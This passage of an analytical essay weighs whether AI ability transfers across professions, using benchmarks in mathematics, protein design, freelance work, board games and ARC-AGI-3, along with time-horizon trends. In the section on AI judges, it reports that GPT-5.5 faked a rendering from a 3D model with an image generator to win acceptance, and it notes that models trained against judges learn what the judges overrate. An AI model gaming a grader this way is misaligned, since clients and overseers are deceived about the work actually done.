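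Litt also saw large differences in how well models performed across branches of mathematics. They were good at optimisation, where he suspected experts at OpenAI had generated a lot of data. They were also good at proving inequalities, where a model can write code to search for counterexamples. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added one or two steps. Litt thought a graduate student with the same knowledge could reason much further.

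These were impressions, and Litt spoke before AI solved problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, so his estimate of what models can prove is out of date. The unevenness is still some evidence that the models had not learned to prove theorems in general, because if they had, their skill should have fallen less sharply in a branch whose literature they knew so well.

Practice on one type of problem can even hinder problem-solving. Sanderson describes an olympiad problem that AI systems, many strong students and the Fields medallist Terence Tao failed to solve. The best solution was extremely simple, but anyone used to olympiad problems would expect an elegant and difficult one. Sanderson thinks people with no such training would probably have done well if given it as a brain-teaser.

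### Protein design

Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models such as RFdiffusion, which learned from known protein structures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its general models can do this with reasoning and code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model trying to design a protein that would attach to the receptor IL-7Rα. The model first proposed ways the two might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support the interaction.

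OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 small proteins designed by GPT-6.2, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. Results varied widely by target, with 18 of the 35 binding to one protein and only one binding to another. 凤凰网科技 compares the overall rate with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

Even the 10.9% result relied partly on specialised models. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but the specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. In another experiment, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70%) for the binding loops of small antibodies worked. That task is easier because it starts with a protein that already binds.

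OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in tests on a computer:

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed piece of structure | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the first task, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the research, notes that the models may have remembered parts of some benchmarks and that they are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. One possible reason for this weakness is that a designer can choose a shape that is easy to reason about with geometry and physics, while someone predicting a structure must work with whatever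 sequence evolution produced. Prediction may therefore depend more on patterns that a model can learn only from many known proteins.

It is unclear how much protein data GPT-6 was trained on. OpenAI certainly had some, because it had earlier trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins together with information about their evolution and function, according to its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. OpenAI also still sells a specialised model for life-sciences research, GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, this model combines GPT-5.5's skill at coding and using tools with greater strength in subjects such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI apparently expects customers to pay for specialisation, even if it builds on a general model.

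### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, a specialised Google DeepMind model leads. Its forecasts of storms' paths were among the most accurate of the 2025 Atlantic season.

A general language model is at a disadvantage in weather forecasting because the most useful information is not in prose. Its training text may include thousands of articles about hurricanes, but a forecast depends on measurements of wind, pressure and temperature across a large part of the atmosphere, and on how similar conditions developed in the past. A general model could still be useful without learning to forecast, by running a specialised forecaster as a tool and explaining the result to a city's emergency planners, but someone would have to train that forecaster on weather data.

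### Freelance work

Most jobs have no specialised AI system to compare with, so the natural comparison for a general model is a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed the projects, taking a median of 11.5 hours at a median price of $200. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

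In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and those made up only 1.2% of the total value. Judges found that 46% of the AI work was of poor quality and 36% had parts missing. One agent, for example, delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise came from better conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 or $150. It also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. No one has published how much these conditions contributed.

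The scoring also makes progress look sudden, because one serious fault can sink a whole project. Suppose that a project has 20 parts, that a client will accept it only if all of them are right, and that errors are independent. If the agent gets each part right with probability *p*, its success rate is

$$\text{success} = p^{20}$$

The agent completes about 2.4% of projects when *p* is 83% and about 16% when *p* is 91.2%, so a moderate improvement in reliability could explain most of the rise. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work. Better checking would help in every category, so the rise may partly reflect a general skill.

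Anthropic could not have trained its model on the test itself, since 230 of the 240 projects are private, but it could have trained on similar work, such as building 3D models in Blender. A score of 15.8% could also mean that the model succeeds at about one project in six in every category, or at most projects in a few categories and hardly any in the rest. Results by category would help most if they came with a list of the categories where the developer had bought training tasks. A large rise in the categories not on that list would be good evidence of transfer.

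The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

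### Why mathematics, code and cybersecurity moved first

Over the past year, AI has improved especially quickly in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, while architects, lawyers and salespeople have seen much less change. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains this with the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how well a robot performs in a simulation and in the real world.

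The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, then transferred the model to a real robot, which could walk without any adjustments. When researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail by trial and error, the hand learned an awkward grip. Lee quotes the robotics executive Brian Machado, who says that walking is easier to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything." With a hammer, the simulation has to reproduce all the forces and friction between tool and hand, and if it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

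Let *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>real</sub>(π) be the success rates of a strategy π in simulation and in reality, and suppose that the simulator is never wrong by more than ε. If π<sub>s</sub> is the best strategy in simulation and π<sub>r</sub> is the best in reality, then

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi_s) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_s) - \varepsilon \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_r) - \varepsilon \ge J_{\text{real}}(\pi_r) - 2\varepsilon$$

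If the simulator's error is at most ε, a robot trained in it will therefore perform at most 2ε worse than the best possible. For example, a simulator accurate to within 2 percentage points guarantees a robot within 4 points of the best. If the simulator overrates some ways of holding a hammer by 30 points, the guarantee is almost worthless, and training may settle on those grips because of the error.

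Lee argues that code and mathematics have almost no gap between training and real use. A Python program follows the same rules in a training environment as in a company's software, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that Lean has checked. Cybersecurity is largely similar. A developer can build a test network with the same server software that a real company uses, and an attempted break-in either works or fails. The test network matches the real one less closely when people are defending the real one.

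Most office jobs involve other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. A model could practise negotiating a lease with a simulated landlord for years and learn only what works on that simulation. Lee infers that this limits how quickly AI can replace workers in such jobs.

The pattern counts against the strongest version of the general view, that practice in mathematics and code transfers fully to other domains. If it did, a model could work out how to negotiate from what it already knew, without practising on a simulated landlord. But AI's impact on a profession is an imperfect measure of its ability. Law firms, for example, may adopt AI slowly because of liability or habit, even where the models are good enough.

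### Tasks that a model cannot repeat thousands of times

Verifiability alone does not explain which fields progressed first. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Sanderson, Patel points out that models have been slow to learn to use websites, even though anyone can check whether a parcel is on its way or a booking exists. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point.

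A developer can make hundreds of identical copies of a software project and ask a model to add the same feature to each. If ten attempts succeed, they must have succeeded because of what the model did, since everything else was the same. But a model that tries to buy the same item from Amazon a thousand times will soon trigger the site's bot defences. Building a copy of the site avoids this, but someone has to build a separate copy for every site.

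Starting a business or trading shares is even harder for a model to learn. If a model runs a shop on 100 different days, its best day may be due to good weather or a local festival. It can't try the same day again because prices and customers change. Current training methods need many attempts because models learn little from each one.

Patel disagrees with Lee about Lean, which he thinks has mattered less than people suppose. When OpenAI's model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, the published version of its reasoning contained no Lean. DeepMind's move from Lean to ordinary language between the 2024 and 2025 olympiads also suggests that formal proofs weren't essential. Sanderson thinks Lean still has an advantage, because an AI could use it to extend a library of checked proofs for years without anyone having to review them.

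Parts of mathematics are also hard to verify. The academics of his day rejected Évariste Galois's papers, but his work on equations led to group theory, which later became important in physics and cryptography. Patel estimates that feedback on such an idea can take a hundred years. Mathematics may therefore be a useful preview of AI research only where experiments quickly show whether an idea is valuable.

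### Robots and the shortage of data

Language models could start from a vast amount of text that people had written for other reasons, but no comparable record exists of what a hand feels and does when it folds a shirt. This hardly matters where simulation works. Figure, for example, says it collected years' worth of simulated walking data in a few hours. But Lee notes that most valuable robot tasks involve objects that are difficult to simulate, such as a rope or a half-full glass of wine.

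For those tasks, a company can pay people to control robots remotely or to record themselves doing the work. It can also deploy robots that don't yet work well and let them learn from their mistakes. These methods are slow. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to record one year of continuous activity. Lee therefore doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years.

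General models may reduce the amount of robot data that companies need, since a model that already understands instructions and recognises objects such as shirts only has to learn the movements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Companies would still need data about touch and force, but better general models could make each recording more useful.

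### Grading by rubric or by another model

The main reply to the verifiability argument is that developers can train models on work that no simple program can check. They can write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain, or have another model do the grading. Patel describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a mathematics model on proofs in ordinary language. One model graded the proofs, and another checked that the grader's criticisms were sound. Patel suspects that developers also use model graders to teach coding agents to write cleaner code, which the usual tests don't measure.

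These methods let models practise more kinds of work, but they have limits. Sanderson thinks models can tell a good student essay from a mediocre one, but can't tell an essay that deserves top marks from one that people would want to read. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects and found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the same projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models, but it then overrated newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and using 3D software is one of the things current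 agents do worst.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That may be enough for RL, which depends on how attempts compare with each other rather than on their absolute quality. But ranking models by their average over many projects is easier than choosing the better of two attempts at one floor plan. An AI judge is also a kind of simulated client, so the problem with the hammer applies too. The more a model trains against the judge, the more likely it is to learn whatever the judge overrates.

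Grading can't replace information about how the world responds. A judge can assess whether a sales email is clear and polite, but it can only guess whether the customer would buy. To find out, a company has to send real emails and record the replies, and those records are domain-specific data.

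## How much data a model needs to learn something new

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill, and it determines how much a shortage of domain-specific data matters. If a firm sends 100 sales emails a day, a model that needs the results of 2,000 emails could learn the job in 20 working days from records the firm produces anyway, while a model that needs 2 million would have to wait about 80 years. New salespeople also have to learn from how customers respond, but most manage it within weeks.

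If models learned as quickly as the first one, the dispute would mostly disappear. Each job would still need its own data, but ordinary work would supply it, and the ability to learn from so little would itself be general. The right experience would still have to exist, because three weeks of replies in a boom can't teach anyone how customers behave in a recession.

### A millionfold gap

Ng had already noted that people cope with more tasks after reading far less than a model. In June 2026 Patel put a number on the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. For someone awake 16 hours a day until the age of 18, that makes

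$$18 \times 365 \times 16 \times 2{,}000 \approx 210\ \text{million words}$$

which is close to Patel's figure of 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that describes the top of the range. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as much text as the person, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million times.

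Patel finds similar gaps in particular skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that, even counting 16 years of earlier physical experience, the teenager needs a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

One objection is that evolution trained the human brain over billions of years. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to contain a pretrained brain. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each person still does the learning within a lifetime. This is a good reply, but it also implies that evolution found settings and goals that AI researchers have yet to find. Better learning algorithms might therefore close much of the gap between models and people.

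Another objection is that people learn from everything they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens have had only 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person. He answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else despite missing much of this input. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential on its own, but sensory experience as a whole may still add a lot, since people who lack one of these senses still have the other.

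Larger models also need less data. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so some people expect size to close the gap. He tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a model that makes the best use of its computation has a parameter term about 0.82 times as large as its data term. In an infinitely large model the parameter term would vanish, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>). Patel rounds this to 10, and a tenfold saving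 is far too small to close even a thousandfold gap.

oneill c, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts Patel's estimate but objects that it is "measuring the wrong loop". A developer pays for pretraining once, so the cost of the next skill depends on how much more data the finished model needs. Patel thinks this is also enormous, with hundreds of experts writing examples and rubrics for each skill. An educated person, he points out, doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

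Patel accepts that AI companies can often afford to train models with low sample efficiency. If a company spends $20 million teaching a model an accounting task and customers use the skill a billion times, the training costs 2 cents per use. If only one firm needs the skill and uses it 10,000 times, the training costs $2,000 per use. Low sample efficiency is therefore a much bigger problem for rare tasks and local customs than for common office work.

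### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests how well trained models learn from experience, using the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game that Epoch AI uses. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it relies on cards more than spatial reasoning, so weak vision shouldn't hold them back.

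In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played the game 10 or 30 times. They had the rules, a map and a card database, and could take notes. They were told that only the last fifth of their games would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. Yet the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

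The models repeatedly made the tactical mistake of taking too much damage. Damage in the game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got 7.7 rounds a day, not much better than the 5.3 rounds of random play. The models also experimented little with their decks. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games.

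Epoch AI then gave the models an expert's advice on how to play. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. This suggests that the models struggled partly because they had trouble applying lessons, as well as discovering them.

Newer models do learn from practice, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. To separate learning from a good start, Epoch AI compares two sets of runs:

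$$\text{learning score} = S_{8} - S_{0}$$

where *S*<sub>8</sub> is the better of two scored games after eight practice games, and *S*<sub>0</sub> is the better of two games without any practice. In July the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Eight games would take an experienced person 16 to 32 hours, so Opus 5.5 learned a fair amount from less than a working week's worth of play.

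GPT-6 Astra improved much more suddenly. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that it got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player Epoch AI tested had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the test is meant to cover.

The benchmark may still understate what models can learn. Generality Labs audited it for Epoch AI and criticised its setup for notes and memory. Generality Labs found that models left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It proposed regular pauses to reorganise the notes, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. An employer would also care whether they do, although a small software change might fix the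 problem.

### Working out the rules of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can learn a new rule from little evidence. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a contest on the second version scored 24%. By March 2026, leading models with suitable software around them had effectively saturated both versions, according to the news site The Decoder.

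The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with hundreds of small games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals, and have to experiment to find out even what counts as winning. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The same model then scored 38.3% while writing a sixth as much text. The model could learn more than its first score suggested, but the original harness kept deleting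 what it had worked out.

GPT-6 Astra has now nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize also counted moves as a measure of how much experience a player needed. The human baseline was the median number of moves among people who completed each level, out of about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

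This is strong evidence for oneill c's distinction. Astra may have needed far more text than a person to acquire its abilities, but it can now learn the rules of a small game from less experience. It does this partly by keeping notes in its own shorthand on where objects are, how they interact and which moves to make next.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Developers could also have trained models on similar games, since 25 of the games are public and anyone can build more. Other tests would help rule this out. *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games that each have their own hidden laws. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees some creative intuition in how Anthropic's Fable plays them.

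### Learning within the context window

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, and so far models do most of their learning on the job there. A new employee who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in 320,000 words in four 40-hour weeks. That is roughly 430,000 tokens, which would fit in the largest current windows, which hold about a million.

An agent fills its context window much faster, because it also has to store its own reasoning and the output of every tool. In EBR-bench, most models had to summarise their context after 250,000 tokens, and did so several times in a single game. Larger windows help, but over months of work a model still has to decide what to keep, and the audit shows that models can do this very badly.

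A model also has to notice when it has found something useful. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. The agents came across solutions but often failed to use them. This shows that experience in a model's context window may not affect what the model does, though the models tested were from April 2026 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

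### Updating the model as it works

Continual learning in the stronger sense means changing a model's parameters while it is in use. The model would then keep what it learned after a conversation ended, and could improve with practice at skills that are hard to write down. But training on new work can damage old skills. For example, training Llama on household chores more than halved its success rate in an online shop. Ordinary RL also needs repeated attempts at the same task, which are rarely possible in real work.

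*ECHO*, a training method published by Microsoft, tries to get more out of each attempt. When an agent types a command, the terminal responds with files, logs or error messages. Standard RL adjusts the model's actions according to the final score and doesn't train it to predict these responses. ECHO does both, so its objective has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{actions}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{responses}}$$

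where the second term measures how badly the model predicts the terminal's responses and λ sets its weight. If an agent fails to install a program because a folder is missing, it gets no reward, but it can still learn what that command does when the folder is missing. The same idea could apply to a customer's reply, although one reply reveals much less about other customers than one error message reveals about other computers.

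CompressARC shows how little data learning can take in a narrow setting. It trains a small network on a single ARC puzzle, with no pretraining or outside data, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20 to 34% of puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 4% in the second. The leading models score far higher, which suggests that prior knowledge helps a great deal even with puzzles designed to require little of it.

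### Practice that a model creates for itself

A model could also make up for low sample efficiency by generating its own experience. One way is to build a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict exactly what a terminal will display after a command. An agent can practise on these predictions instead of on a real terminal, but it will learn any mistakes they contain.

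Training a world model requires data on actions and their results. An agent that only pursues its assigned task keeps seeing the same few situations. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) therefore has the agent explore on a random share of its turns, with instructions to try a wide range of things and avoid repeating itself.

Induction Labs, an AI company, went further by letting a model choose what to explore. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that David Li's method produced up to five times more diverse states, meaning situations the terminal could be in. The company used this experience to train a world model of the terminal, with no human-supervised data at that stage. The resulting model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it had not trained on.

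The result suggests that a model can find useful training data without people choosing the tasks. However, a world model predicts what a terminal will do, and a model that does this well may still be bad at fixing software. Diverse data isn't always useful either, since a model could create endless new states by giving files random names. Beating GPT-5.6 Sol after practising specifically on terminals is also weaker evidence than beating a specialised rival, because Sol is a general model that OpenAI had already surpassed with GPT-6 Astra.

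The experience Li's model collected was still domain-specific data, even though no expert had to write it. A model also can't explore how real customers react as easily as it can explore a terminal.

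## What each answer implies for the pace of progress and the timing of transformative AI

If AI needs separate training experience for every profession, the timing of transformative AI depends on how quickly companies can collect that experience, one profession after another. If enough skills carry over between professions, progress in one also speeds up progress in the others.

### How a little transfer adds up

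Take *D* fields of work. A unit of training effort in one field raises an AI system's ability there by 1 and its ability in every other field by *t*. Burnham's contingent world is close to *t* = 0 and his deep world to *t* = 1. The average gain per unit of effort is

$$g = \frac{1+(D-1)t}{D}$$

The table gives the results for 100 fields. The last column assumes that the developer spreads its effort evenly.

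| Transfer *t* | Average gain per unit | Units needed to raise all 100 fields by 1 | Share of each field's gain that comes from training in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 9.2 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% |

With 100 fields, transfer of 1% between fields halves the training needed for broad progress, and transfer of 10% cuts it to about one-eleventh. At 10%, each field gets most of its improvement from training in the other 99. Yet a researcher who trained a model on law would find that its performance in nursing improved only a tenth as much as its performance in law, and might conclude that training is domain-specific.

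Where a developer spends effort changes how the gains are distributed across fields, but not the average gain. If *t* is 0.1 and a developer spends 100 units on code alone, code improves by 100 and every other field by 10. If the developer spreads the 100 units evenly, every field improves by 10.9. The other fields therefore gain almost as much when all the effort goes to code, but anyone who judged their progress by progress in code would overestimate it tenfold.

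The equation leaves out a lot. It uses one value of *t* for every pair of fields, although experiments found that training on logic helped mathematics far more than the reverse. It also adds up gains that may overlap. If accounting, law and nursing each teach a model to check its work, the model learns that habit only once, and much of the elevenfold saving disappears. The equation assumes that effort costs the same in every field and never has diminishing returns. However high *t* is, training in other fields can't supply a fact known only inside one firm. The equation also keeps *t* fixed, whereas Mechanize predicts that it will rise as training becomes more varied.

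Experiments don't give a reliable value for *t* either. Xi and colleagues' larger model gained 41 points in the environments it practised in and 3.4 in others, which suggests a *t* of about 0.08 and a ninefold saving. But the 18 models that Hu and colleagues compared got worse, on average, outside the fields they had trained on. With 100 fields, a loss in each of the other 99 of just over 1% of the gain in the trained field would cancel the average improvement.

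### What each view predicts

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model can complete on its own half the time. On METR's software and research tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

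Let each doubling count as one unit of ability. If a developer puts a share *s* of its effort into code, code improves at a rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*, and a field with no training of its own improves at a rate of *t*. The neglected field's speed relative to code is then

$$\frac{t}{s+(1-s)t}$$

With half the effort going to code and the code horizon doubling every four months, the neglected field's horizon doubles every six months if *t* is 0.5, every 22 months if *t* is 0.1, and never if *t* is 0.

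People who believe in one general ability should expect models to improve at other work nearly as fast as they do at coding, even where they start from a lower level. People who think each field needs its own data should expect similar improvement only in fields where someone pays for the training. If varied training makes models general, progress in neglected fields should start to speed up without new data from those fields.

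The views also differ on the order in which AI learns to do different jobs. Most fields should improve together if transfer is strong, but if it is weak, developers would start where the value is high and the data is cheap. If covering 1,000 occupations costs $68 billion, the average is $68 million each. A company would pay that for software engineering, but for an occupation with 500 workers worldwide, the same amount comes to $136,000 per worker.

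Some people in the industry already focus mainly on the most valuable fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark covering 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the best models to matter most. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They expect AI's impact, which is already very uneven, to become more so because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. But that price would lead customers to adopt AI in the most valuable fields first even if *t* were 1. The order of adoption is therefore weak evidence about transfer, and less useful than the order in which models become capable in each field.

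### Time horizons outside software

METR compared nine benchmarks in July 2025. It assumed that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task, roughly according to

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 \ell)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. When only a model's overall score was public, METR set β to 0.6, its average on software tasks, and found the *h* that would produce that score. With this β and no guessing, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. When METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

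Time horizons for software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold increase takes about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

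Strong transfer would produce similar speeds of improvement from very different starting levels. So would training models directly on computer use, and Anthropic, for one, was paying for computer-use environments in 2025. Some of the low starting level on computer use may also have had little to do with reasoning. METR notes that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that OSWorld's creators examined on that computer-use benchmark.

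Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double the measure METR used, but this slow progress is not a clear counterexample, because the system is not a language model that also learned mathematics and code. It shows that driving is hard, but not how much a general model's other training would help with driving.

The comparison also omits the fields where the views differ most. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through RL. Fields where nobody can score the work cheaply might show a much slower trend, or none.

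METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends outside software, though METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to a day's work by an employee who knows the organisation. This difference bears on the question of data because much of the employee's advantage is local information.

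The software trend is less precise than it looks. METR (2026) updated its tasks and again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but it reused its old estimates for the earliest models. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original set had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range where the best models were improving in 2025. With 14 independent tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The recent pace is also uncertain. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five, while others put the recent doubling time at four months.

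The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review updated in October 2026, that the best models can do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, would require another 5.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, models would get there in August 2028. In a field that is 50 times behind but improving equally fast, they would get there in mid-2030. In a field that starts level with software but takes 20 months per doubling, they would get there in 2036. Starting far behind therefore delays a field by about two years, while improving five times more slowly can delay it by nearly a decade.

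### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

The ECI covers more kinds of test than METR's software tasks. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. For earlier models without reasoning training, the rate was 6 points a year. Extended to 12 November 2026, the line reaches 168, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record is 164.5 to 174.

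Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point, though Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

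Progress has not been equally fast in every field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index and 164 on the software-only version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software, despite a lower overall score. Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the usual rate. That gap is small, but OpenAI and Anthropic both train heavily on mathematics and code, so this is a weak test of whether ability transfers between fields.

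Growing budgets could explain a steady rise in the index whatever the value of *t*, just as they could explain the correlations between tests. If most of the money goes into fields that benchmarks cover, the index will also rise faster than AI's ability at other work.

Epoch AI has some evidence of such a gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the organisation's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points available. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmark scores and useful work partly to benchmarks being made up of tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers training models for the tests. But few developers can have copied Epoch's tasks, so an average of 65% suggests that *t* is well above zero.

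### How far progress depends on investment

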